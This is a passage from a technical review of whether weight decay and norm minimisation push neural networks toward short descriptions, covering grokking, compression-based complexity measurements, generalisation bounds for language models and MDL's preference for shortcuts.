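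This balance also applies to weights the function hardly needs. Because Adam divides by the size of the gradient, a weight with tiny, noisy gradients gets updates as large as any other weight's. It keeps fluctuating around zero, and on a grid with a spacing of 1/256 it would usually be about ten grid points away from zero. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduces the fluctuations but also slows the decay.

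Muon, a newer optimiser, replaces the update to each weight matrix with a matrix that stretches all directions about equally. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and for Muon's update this is about 1, apart from a scale factor in some implementations. By the same argument as for AdamW, decay then limits the spectral norm of the weights to 1/λ. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) analyse this link in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*.

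Neither limit counts non-zero weights:

| Matrix | Non-zero weights | Squared 2-norm | Largest weight | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single 1, otherwise zeros | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation of 1,000 items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 × 1,000, all ones | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

A matrix's spectral norm can be a poor guide to its description length. A typical permutation matrix for 1,000 items takes about 8,529 bits to specify, yet it has the same spectral norm as a matrix whose only non-zero weight is 1. The 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of ones takes a few words to describe, but its spectral norm is a thousand times larger. A limit on the largest weight is even less informative. Musat's theorem holds even when that limit is 1, so every computable function has a looped network within it. In May, Musat left open how spectral norms relate to program length.

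### Networks that ignore the scale of their weights

Normalisation layers rescale a layer's outputs to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before them by a positive number doesn't change the function. Similarly, in a typical transformer, we can multiply all the matrices that write into the running vector at each position by the same positive number without changing the function. The norm of these weights can therefore shrink towards zero while the function stays the same, so penalising the norm cannot favour one function over another, at least when the weights are continuous.

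Decay still affects training, because it changes the effective learning rate. Van Laarhoven (2017) made this point in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. If the function depends only on the direction of the weight vector, halving the vector doubles the gradient. The same step also turns a vector of half the length through twice the angle, so under SGD each step now turns the weights four times as far. Gradient steps lengthen the vector and decay shortens it. The two effects balance when each step turns the weights by about

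√(2ηλ) radians

The same formula holds for AdamW if successive gradients are nearly independent. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the angle is about 0.008 radians. In such a network, stronger decay has much the same effect as a higher learning rate.

This problem doesn't affect Musat's theorem, because his looped transformer has no normalisation layers. Ordinary language models have them, so an experiment in which decay improves a language model is weak evidence for the theorem unless the experimenters tuned the learning rate separately for each strength of decay.

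### Norm minimisation after memorisation

The best evidence that weight decay can drive generalisation comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022 for small arithmetic tasks. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) explains the delay as a slow search for smaller weights among those that already fit the training data.

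His simplest example is a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to learn addition from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit it perfectly. Training that starts from (−1, 1) soon moves the weights near (0, 2), where the model predicts 10 for 3 + 5. The loss is flat along the line of perfect fits, so only weight decay moves the weights along it. With the penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²), the difference between the two weights shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the training time. The weights drift to about (1, 1), where the model adds correctly, and halving λ doubles the time this takes.

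For larger networks, Musat assumes a squared-error loss, a smooth network with at least as many weights as training outputs, and gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Close to the set of perfect fits, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to the set, so it keeps the weights near the set but hardly moves them along it. As λ tends to zero, weight decay moves the weights along the set in the direction that reduces the 2-norm fastest. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir reached a very similar result in *A theoretical framework for grokking*. The weights first converge quickly to a set where the gradient of the loss is zero, then drift slowly along it towards smaller norms.

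In both results, training reduces the norm of the weights from wherever memorisation ended, so it can stop at a local minimum. Neither result guarantees the global minimum that the theorem about program length requires.

Musat's proof also assumes that the set of perfect fits has no singular points, such as places where two sheets of solutions cross. He shows that this is true for almost every choice of real-valued targets, but the exceptions can include the zeros and ones of ordinary class labels. For example, when two successive weights a and b in a linear network must have a product of zero, the perfect fits are the lines a = 0 and b = 0. The norm is smallest where these lines cross, which is where the assumption fails.

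The addition example also shows that the squared 2-norm can favour more non-zero weights, not fewer:

| Weights | Non-zero count | 1-norm | Squared 2-norm | Prediction for 3 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

A penalty on the non-zero count would have kept the wrong solution. Weight decay finds the right one because the squared norm is smallest when the weights are equal. This result supports the claim that norm minimisation causes grokking, but not that it does so by finding a sparse network or a short program. With only two weights, the theorem about long programs has no bearing on which solution decay finds.

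Musat compared the actual training steps with the predicted direction in small ReLU networks that learned modular addition (the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number). The two agreed most closely during the delayed generalisation. He also simulated the process for addition modulo 37, with 512 hidden units and 70% of the number pairs for training. At every step he solved for the best second layer exactly, which kept the training error at zero, and moved only the first layer along the predicted path. In five runs, test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The first layer had arranged the numbers on circles, as earlier researchers had found in trained networks.

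The theory does not cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and language modelling. That loss keeps falling as a network becomes more confident, so a network with finite weights has no set of perfect fits for training to move along.

### Measured complexity during grokking

A falling norm doesn't necessarily mean a shorter description. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues compare a network whose weights are all 10 with one whose weights are all 1. Both are very simple, but their norms differ greatly. They estimated description length directly while small transformers learned arithmetic modulo 113. Each operation has 12,769 possible equations, and they trained on 20% of them for addition and multiplication and 30% for subtraction and division.

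Compressing the raw weights reveals little, because most of their digits are noise left over from the random start and the random batches. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplify the network before compressing it:

1. They replace weight matrices by approximations of lower rank, which need fewer numbers, and round the numbers to multiples of a common step.
2. They reject the result if it changes the training loss by ε or more, with ε = 1 in the main experiments.
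3. They compress what remains with bzip2, a standard file compressor, and search for the rank and rounding settings that give the smallest file.

This produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than compressing the raw weights. The estimated complexity rose while the networks memorised the training equations and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation it stayed high and the networks never generalised. The pattern was the same for several values of ε.

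The tolerance is generous, though, so the compressed network can be much worse than the original. If the loss is the usual average in natural logarithms, an increase of 1 can lower the typical probability of the correct answer from nearly 100% to 37%. For comparison, guessing gives a loss of 4.7.

For their main result, DeMoss and colleagues trained networks with weight decay, random noise added to the weights, and a penalty on spectral entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate a matrix. Networks trained with weight decay alone also grokked, but their measured complexity ended up higher. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed these networks by rounding without the low-rank step, they could not detect the rise and fall in complexity for addition and subtraction. The evidence about weight decay alone therefore depends on the compression method.

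Their explanation is that weight decay limits the range of a weight but not its precision. Halving the range saves only one bit per weight, and the remaining digits can still store information. Noise on the weights prevents training from storing information in the finest digits.

Even after grokking, the measured descriptions are long. The one-layer transformer's stated dimensions imply about 226,000 weights, or 7.2 million bits at 32 bits each. A reduction by a factor of 30 to 40 leaves roughly 200,000 bits. Listing the answers to the 2,554 training equations takes only about 17,400 bits, and a program for modular addition needs at most a few hundred. Compression gives only an upper limit on description length, so the true length may be much smaller. Complexity falls during generalisation, but these measurements don't establish that training gets near the shortest program.

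### Estimates for larger networks

In 2026, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues extended such measurements to larger networks in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*. They round each weight to an 8-bit code and split the codes into eight bit-planes, the first containing the most significant bit of every weight, the second containing the next bit, and so on. They cut each plane into blocks of up to 4 × 4 bits and look up each block's complexity in a table. The table comes from running huge numbers of small Turing machines and counting how often they output each block. Simple blocks appear more often. Repeats of a block add only the logarithm of its number of occurrences. They divide the total by the total for random weights, so 100% means no detectable structure.

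In networks with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights that classified images of clothing, this ratio fell as the number of training images and the test accuracy rose. It reached about 5% in the largest network. In a run that overfitted, the ratio rose again. In a grokking experiment, it stayed high while test loss was high, fell once the network generalised, and then kept falling. It also fell during the training of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, even after the loss had levelled off. Compressing the raw weights of the clothing classifiers with gzip showed no such trend.

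Earlier work points the same way. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) studied networks with two-valued weights. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report that estimates from the same kind of table tracked learning in these networks better than entropy did. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) found lower estimates for pretrained image models than for the same models before training.

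The ratio is hard to translate into bits. There are only 65,536 possible 4 × 4 blocks, but one bit-plane of the largest clothing classifier contains about 856,000 blocks. In a random plane nearly every pattern occurs, and further blocks only raise the counts of patterns that have already appeared. Describing a random plane actually takes one bit per weight, however large the plane is. The method also ignores the order of the blocks. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues discuss the saturation of block patterns and argue that the ratio can still distinguish more complex networks from simpler ones.

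Some of the fall could reflect the spread of the weights instead of any pattern in them. Suppose the weights range from −1 to 3 and most are close to zero. An 8-bit code covering this range gives every weight below 1 a top bit of 0, so the top plane is almost all zeros and looks very simple. Clipping extreme weights would reduce this effect, but the main trends persisted when Bakhtiarifard and colleagues tried it, which suggests that outliers are not the whole explanation.

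These experiments vary the amount of data, the size of the network and the training time, but not the strength of decay, so they can't show that decay caused the fall. They also measure the stored weights, and another network could compute the same function with simpler or more complicated weights.

### Other routes to generalisation

Training can favour simple solutions even while norms grow. Razin and Cohen (2020) proved this for a small case in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*. They trained a product of matrices, without weight decay, to fill in a 2 × 2 table with one missing entry x:

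| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The familiar matrix norms are smallest at x = 0. But if the product starts with a positive determinant, gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps it positive. Let d be the current prediction for the lower right entry. Once the two entries known to be 1 are nearly right, the determinant is about xd − 1, so the absolute value of x must be larger than about 1/d. As d approaches its target of 0, x grows without limit. When d is 0.001, x is at least about 1,000, and the table is very close to rank one, meaning that one row is almost a multiple of the other. Training therefore moves towards low rank while every norm grows.

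Weight decay would eventually stop this growth, so the example doesn't refute a theory about decay. But it shows that a preference for small norms can't explain everything gradient descent favours. Musat accepts that training has other biases and suggests they may still relate to measures of complexity.

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) describes work in which Kumar and colleagues observed a form of grokking without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. They attribute the delay in generalisation to a change of training regime. At first the weights barely move, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Later it learns new features that suit the task, and generalises. Lyu and colleagues proved that a similar transition can be sharp with a small amount of weight decay.

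In other settings, grokking required a penalty. Miller and colleagues produced grokking in linear regression with two training points and four inputs: x, x², x³ and sin(100x). Only x was useful, but its weight started at 0.0005 and the other three at 0.9. The model fitted both points early, but test accuracy caught up only after weight decay had reduced the misleading weights. Without decay, the model did not grok, and neither did their Gaussian-process classifiers without the complexity term.

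They also added 10 to 40 random bits to the inputs of small neural networks that learned arithmetic. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of extra bits. This fits the idea that irrelevant inputs give a network more ways to memorise, and that training must then undo this memorisation.

So weight decay is one cause of delayed generalisation, but not a necessary one. Defenders of the norm-based view can reply that other features of training also keep weights small. Musat lists early stopping, small initial weights and SGD noise among them. Deciding between the explanations would require checking whether the weight norm falls during grokking without decay, and whether holding the norm constant prevents generalisation.

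### Weight decay in language models

Weight decay has a different main effect in language models that see each text only once. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it lowers the training loss and helps prevent sudden training failures in bfloat16. They attribute the benefit to the way decay changes the effective learning rate during training. The benefit can't come mainly from replacing memorised answers with a shorter rule, because such models have little opportunity to memorise.

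Training on repeated data is a better test, and there Kim and colleagues' much stronger decay helped keep larger models from doing worse. We would expect this if decay favoured short descriptions, because memorising the text takes many bits. But raising λ from the usual 0.1 to their best value of 3.2 also lowers AdamW's limit on the largest weight from 10 to 0.31. At the same learning rate, it also makes the weights turn about 5.7 times as fast, by the square-root formula above. Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate along with decay, so a badly chosen learning rate is less likely to explain the gain, but they did not measure description length.

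Their results for ensembles are harder to reconcile with the idea that decay finds the best short description. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models gave a lower test loss than the best limit they projected for a single model with tuned decay. An ensemble has more weights and a larger total norm than any of its members. They also trained a single model, an eighth of the ensemble's size, to imitate the ensemble, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

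A better network of that size therefore exists, but ordinary training with tuned decay did not find it. We don't know whether this network has a smaller norm or a shorter description than the one ordinary training found. If it does, the optimiser failed to reach a better minimum, as it did in the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues. If it doesn't, the norm is a poor guide to which network will do best on new text. Measuring the norm and compressed size of both networks would answer the question and take little compute.

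Lovelace and colleagues found less overfitting with stronger decay, but the same range of explanations could account for this result. No published experiment on language models appears to separate a preference for short descriptions from the other effects of decay.

### Musat's untested predictions

Some of Musat's predictions from May bear on this gap. Testing whether decay helps more on tasks with short programs requires a careful choice of tasks. For example, replacing the numbers in addition modulo 113 with arbitrary symbols, using one random table for the inputs and another for the answers, adds about 1,200 bits to the shortest program. But the relabelled task is no harder for a network that receives and returns the numbers as unrelated tokens. Its initial weights are drawn at random in the same way for every token, so training proceeds the same way on average, whatever the strength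 of decay.

Random finite-state machines would be more suitable. Such a machine reads a string of bits, moves between a fixed number of states, and then accepts or rejects the string. A typical machine with 10 states takes roughly 50 bits to specify, and one with 1,000 states takes roughly 12,000, if machines that differ only in how their states are numbered count as the same. Experimenters could train looped networks on machines of different sizes, adjusting the amount of data so that all tasks reach the same test accuracy without weight decay. They would then add decay, retuning the learning rate for each strength. If Musat is right, the improvement from decay should shrink as the number of states grows.

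Parity and long addition are natural tests of Musat's prediction about networks whose number of passes can grow. One would train a looped network and an ordinary stack with the same number of distinct weights on short inputs, then compare them on longer ones. The norm-based view implies that weight decay should increase the looped network's advantage. An advantage alone would not be enough to support the view, since the loop already suits the task.

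Testing the prediction that lower precision strengthens the bias requires a similar comparison. The experiment needs runs with and without weight decay at each of several fixed grid steps. If coarse weights help equally with and without decay, the benefit comes from precision alone. The results would support the theorem only if decay helped more on coarse grids than on fine ones.

Musat's prediction that the squared 2-norm tracks the non-zero count in 4-bit and 8-bit networks does not hold exactly. A weaker version, that the two measures rank networks in the same order, is easy to test by training many quantised networks on the same task with different strengths of weight decay. The test could also record what share of the non-zero weights have the smallest size, δ. In a minimum-norm network for a long program, this share should be close to 100%. If the share in a trained network were as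 low as in rounded Gaussian weights, about 2.5% at 8 bits, the network would be far from the kind of minimum the theorem describes.

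## Whether a short description explains generalisation

If training did find networks with short descriptions, a counting argument would guarantee that they do well on new examples from the same source. The argument is short, and the disagreement is about how much it explains.

### Few hypotheses have short codes

A hypothesis that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs gets all n independent examples right with probability at most e^(−εn), as in the proof by Buzaglo and colleagues. A hypothesis with a 10% error rate would fit 200 examples by luck less than once in 400 million tries.

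A learner searches through many hypotheses, though, and with enough of them some bad one will fit by luck. A code limits how many there are. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all hypotheses h is at most 1, where L(h) is the length of the codeword for h in bits. We can therefore allow each hypothesis a probability r · 2^(−L(h)) of a lucky fit and still keep the total below r. Setting e^(−εn) equal to this allowance gives a bound for every hypothesis that fits all n examples. With probability at least 1 − r,

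error ≤ [ L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/r) ] / n

For a hypothesis of 1,000 bits, 10,000 examples and r = 0.01, the error is at most 7%. If the hypothesis makes some mistakes in training, the standard bound on the gap between training error and true error is the square root of half that 7%, or about 19 percentage points. Bushnaq's bound for Bayesian learners is similar but uses the share of weight space instead of the codeword.

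We have to fix the code before seeing the data, but the derivation doesn't require us to give short codewords to simple functions. A code that gave its shortest codewords to the most convoluted functions would yield an equally valid bound, but the bound would be useless because those functions wouldn't fit real data. So the bound explains why a hypothesis with a short codeword generalises once it fits the data, but not why such a hypothesis fits real data in the first place.

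This is compatible with Sterkenburg and colleagues' view that no theorem links an individual model's simplicity to its success on new data. Guarantees of generalisation come from choosing a small set of hypotheses in advance, and every hypothesis, however complex, belongs to some small set.

### A bound from the weight norm

In the November version, Musat applies this argument to his row-by-row code for looped networks. For a ternary network, the norm is the number of non-zero weights W. If such a network fits all n training samples and halts on every input, then with probability at least 1 − r

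error < [ W log₂ W + C·W + ln(1/r) ] / n

where C is a constant. With 10,000 non-zero weights and a million samples, the first term is 10,000 × 13.3 / 1,000,000, or about 0.13. Musat leaves C unspecified, and each unit of C adds another 0.01. The signs and row markers alone take a few bits per weight. In his derivation C also covers the program that simulates the network, although the counting argument needs only a code for the weights.

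The bound is somewhat looser than necessary because it omits the factor ln 2. Including it lowers the first term to 0.09. If the network makes any mistakes in training, Musat's other bound applies, and its first term alone allows a gap of 0.36.

The size of the network doesn't matter, since zero weights add nothing. The proof also requires only the counting half of the main theorem, so it would still hold if there were an error in the construction that turns programs into networks.

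The bound guarantees nothing unless there are more than log₂ W samples per non-zero weight. The Inception network that memorised random labels had 1.65 million weights. A ternary network with that many non-zero weights would need over 34 million samples, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Finer grids require far more samples. At a step of 1/256, one unit of the squared 2-norm can come from 65,536 non-zero weights, so a network with a squared norm of 10,000 would need at least 8.7 billion samples.

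### Bounds for language models

A useful bound for a trained network requires a short code for it. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes how Lotfi and colleagues found such codes in 2022. They trained networks within a small subspace of the possible weights, rounded the result, and used a code based on the universal prior. In 2024 they extended the method to language models.

Their first bounds for language models treated whole documents as the independent examples. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that these models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. A useful bound therefore required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance.

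Later bounds count tokens instead of documents as examples. They consider how well the model would predict each token if it were drawn again with the preceding text fixed. This gives far more examples, but the guarantee covers other possible continuations of the training text, not new documents.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token bound. Let c be the model's description length in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) divided by the number of training tokens, ignoring a small extra term. If V is the number of different tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies, the gap is at most

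c ln V + (Σ + √2) √c

plus any loss from rounding the weights. For a typical model with 50,000 different tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, they get a gap of about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, and uniform guessing would give 10.8. The bound therefore rules out pure memorisation, but it would allow the loss on redrawn tokens to be almost double the training loss.

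### Coding the training run

Rounding uses the same number of bits for every weight, however little the network has learned. Prequential coding avoids this by encoding the training data instead of the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each batch using its network's current predictions, then both train on that batch. At the end, the receiver has the same trained network without being sent any weights. The total code length is the sum of the losses on each batch, measured just before the networks train on it.

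This code is long when the data are unpredictable, because it records the exact training text. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) shortens it by having the network, called the student, generate candidate batches from its own predictions. A teacher network trained on real data then chooses among them so that the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution. The receiver can generate the same candidates from a shared random seed, so the sender transmits only the index of the chosen batch, which takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student.

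For example, if the divergence is 0.05 bits per token, a batch of a million tokens takes about 50,000 bits to encode, plus at most 37 bits of overhead. Prequential coding would take 4 million bits for the same batch if the student's loss were 4 bits per token.

For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, Qiu and colleagues report code lengths near 1 bit per weight, and the rate falls as models grow. The previous best bounds used 4 bits per weight. The table shows the results of the formula above at these rates for 50,000 different tokens and Σ = 0.1, without any loss from rounding.

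| Bits per weight | c, nats per token | Bound on the gap, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.139 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.39 |

Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, and so did ensembles. As Qiu and colleagues added members to an ensemble, up to eight networks of 77 million weights each, the code for matching a single network's final loss got shorter. This weakens one objection to the idea that short descriptions explain generalisation. Kim and colleagues' ensembles beat single models despite having more weights and a larger total norm, but their descriptions were not necessarily longer. The comparison isn't exact, because all the members in Qiu's experiment learned from one teacher and one stream of selected text.

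The bound holds for the student, which learned by imitating the teacher, but not for the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) raises the same problem for compression bounds in general. The code's length also can't reflect the drop in complexity that DeMoss and colleagues measured during grokking, because the code only gets longer as training continues, even if the network forgets what it memorised.

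### Information absorbed and information that helps

A prequential code describes the data and the network together, so we have to subtract the data's share of the code length to isolate the network's. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, subtract the final network's total loss on the training labels and call the result the regret. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's expected loss on the same number of new labels.

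The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 yes-or-no labels. In the last column, the network memorises labels set by coin tosses and gives even odds on new inputs.

| Bits | Labels that follow a rule | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential code | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Final network, training labels | 500 | 0 |
| Final network, new labels | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Regret | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Excess description length | 2,000 | 0 |

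The regret includes everything the network learned, but the excess description length includes only what helps with new examples. The difference is the generalisation gap, which is 500 bits for the rule and 10,000 bits for the coin tosses.

Yang and colleagues prove that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of its trained weights. The code used to measure this length depends on how likely the training procedure is to produce those weights. Yang and colleagues use this result to bound the generalisation error. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report correlations above 0.9 between regret and generalisation error.

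A high correlation is unsurprising. If the final network fits the training labels perfectly, the regret equals the prequential code length, which is the sum of the losses on each batch before the network trains on it. Each batch therefore acts first as a small test set. Regret can measure generalisation without separate test data, but a low regret is largely another description of good generalisation.

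Donoway and colleagues prove that the excess description length is at least zero on average, provided that no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. Training long after overfitting begins can violate this condition. A network that memorises coin tosses and then gives confident answers on new inputs would have a negative excess description length, because the many bits it has absorbed make its predictions worse.

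### A penalty calibrated to the code length

These bounds apply to whatever network training happens to produce. Musat also asks what a norm penalty would select if training could minimise it exactly. Let ℓ(f) be the number of bits needed for the training labels given a function f, and let B be the smallest possible value of ℓ(f) + K(f), the total length of a two-part code. Musat minimises

ℓ(f) + λ N(f)  with  λ = log₂ B / δᵖ

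where N(f) is the neural complexity. By the main theorem, N(f) / δᵖ is about K(f) / log₂ K(f), so the penalty is about

K(f) · log₂ B / log₂ K(f)

If B is a million bits and the limiting formula is exact, a program of a million bits gets a penalty of a million. A program of 1,000 bits gets a penalty of 2,000, twice what it should be, but the extra 1,000 bits are only 0.1% of B. The relative error is large only for programs that are very short compared with B, where it hardly affects the total. As B grows, the ratio of the total to B therefore tends to 1 for the function that minimises the penalised loss.

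If the coefficient λ is too small, minimising the penalised loss can favour memorisation. With ternary weights and λ = 1, a million-bit program would add only about 50,000 to the loss, so using one to save 60,000 bits on the labels would lower the total.

Setting the right coefficient requires knowing B, the length of the best code, before finding that code, which Musat calls an oracle condition. The coefficient depends on B only through its logarithm, so overestimating B by a factor of 1,000 in the example raises λ by half, and the total length can exceed the optimum by at most about half. Ordinary training averages the loss over the examples, so the coefficient must also be divided by the number of examples, and a fixed decay strength of 0.1 does not follow this rule.

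The result concerns the length of the code and doesn't determine which function the minimiser selects. A function with a total code length of a million bits could be changed to reverse its answer on every input longer than those in the training set. This might take 100 extra bits, or 0.01% of the total, so the guarantee doesn't exclude the altered function. The two functions do equally well on new inputs no longer than the training inputs, but they disagree on all longer ones.

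### Whether any function can be made simple

In a programming language with a built-in instruction for that reversal, the altered function could have the shorter program. For this objection, Musat cites the philosophers Daniel Herrmann (2020) in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* and Sven Neth (2023) in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. On finite data, one can choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity.

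Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept this point about absolute simplicity but argue that we still need some preference among functions. In their example, a function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and we know three of its values: 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. 19^16 functions fit these values, and each possible output for input 0 occurs in exactly 19^15 of them. Without a preference among functions, we therefore can't infer anything from the data about the output for input 0.

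The obvious guess is f₁(x) = x, which predicts 0. But

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

also fits if we take remainders after division by 19, and it predicts 9. The straight lines form a class of 361 functions that contains f₁. The cubics that begin with x³ − 4x² form a class of the same size that contains f₂. A code could give either function a codeword of 9 bits, and the counting bound would then be the same for both.

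The past success of straight lines doesn't justify expecting them to work again. Earlier problems are themselves a dataset and, by the same count, leave every function equally possible for the next problem unless we already have a preference. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this objection to Goldblum and colleagues' 2024 argument that networks generalise because they and real-world data share a preference for low complexity.

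Their own proposal replaces simplicity with accessibility. Someone who has a copy of *Hamlet* can refer to the text by its title, while someone without one needs the whole text. They model an observer as a universal machine with an extra tape q that holds all the information the observer already has. Solomonoff's method then favours programs that are short given q. For any data x and any rival predictor p, they prove

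loss of the universal predictor − loss of p ≤ I(p : x | q) + constant

where I(p : x | q) is the number of bits that access to p would save in describing x to someone who already has q. A rival can therefore do much better only if it contains information about the data that the observer lacks.

This gives a reply to the objection about languages. If the observer already had a language in which f₂ is short, that language is on the tape and f₂ is accessible. If someone designs the language after seeing the three examples, it contains up to 12.7 bits about them, which is the information in three values with 19 possibilities each. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can be expected to create much information of this kind, even if it makes random choices.

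The reply makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but it doesn't make simplicity objective, since observers with different information will find different functions accessible. The theorem is also only comparative. Ebtekar and colleagues say that we can't be sure the universal predictor will be accurate, only that no realistic alternative will be much better. The universal predictor is also not computable, and any computable predictor can do infinitely worse than some rival.

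Their title claims more than the argument supports. They show that some preference has to come from outside the data, and they offer a principled candidate. But they leave open whether the bias of real networks extends to all short programs, although they think frontier AI systems roughly approximate universal induction. A narrower preference can also explain success in a single domain. An image classifier that treats an object the same wherever it appears needs no general preference for short programs, although this doesn't explain why treating objects that way suits photographs.

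### When the simpler function is the wrong one

A preference for short descriptions can favour a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose a network must tell cows from camels, and 99% of the training photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand. A rule that looks only at the background might take 2,000 bits to describe, while a rule that recognises the animals might take 20,000. The background rule gets 1% of the training labels wrong, and correcting them takes about 0.08 bits per photograph, averaged over the whole training set.

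| Training photographs | Background rule, total bits | Animal rule, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,800 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82,800 | 20,000 |

MDL selects the background rule until there are about 223,000 photographs. If the background predicted the label perfectly, no amount of data would change the choice. The counting bound holds throughout, because the background rule does well on new photographs from the same source. The rule fails on photographs of cows on a beach, which the bound does not cover.

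The same trade-off affects rare cases. If a rule applies to one input in 10,000 and saves 10 bits each time, it saves 0.001 bits per example on average. A rule that takes 500 bits to describe is worth including only after 500,000 examples. Donoway and colleagues find that structure learned on rare inputs adds little to expected generalisation. But a model with low average loss can still fail on a rare input that is important, such as an unusual symptom of a dangerous disease.

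Some of the small experiments already show such harm. The shorter network that Abudy and colleagues obtained for their fragment of English ruled out something the grammar allows. More training data hurt Mingard's networks on seven-input parity, probably because of a preference for simple functions.

Collecting more data of the same kind corrects the first of these errors, because with enough examples the missing rule saves more description length than it adds. It doesn't correct a shortcut that never fails in training. Correcting that shortcut requires either examples in which it disagrees with the intended rule, such as photographs of cows on sand, or a preference for the intended rule based on something other than its length.
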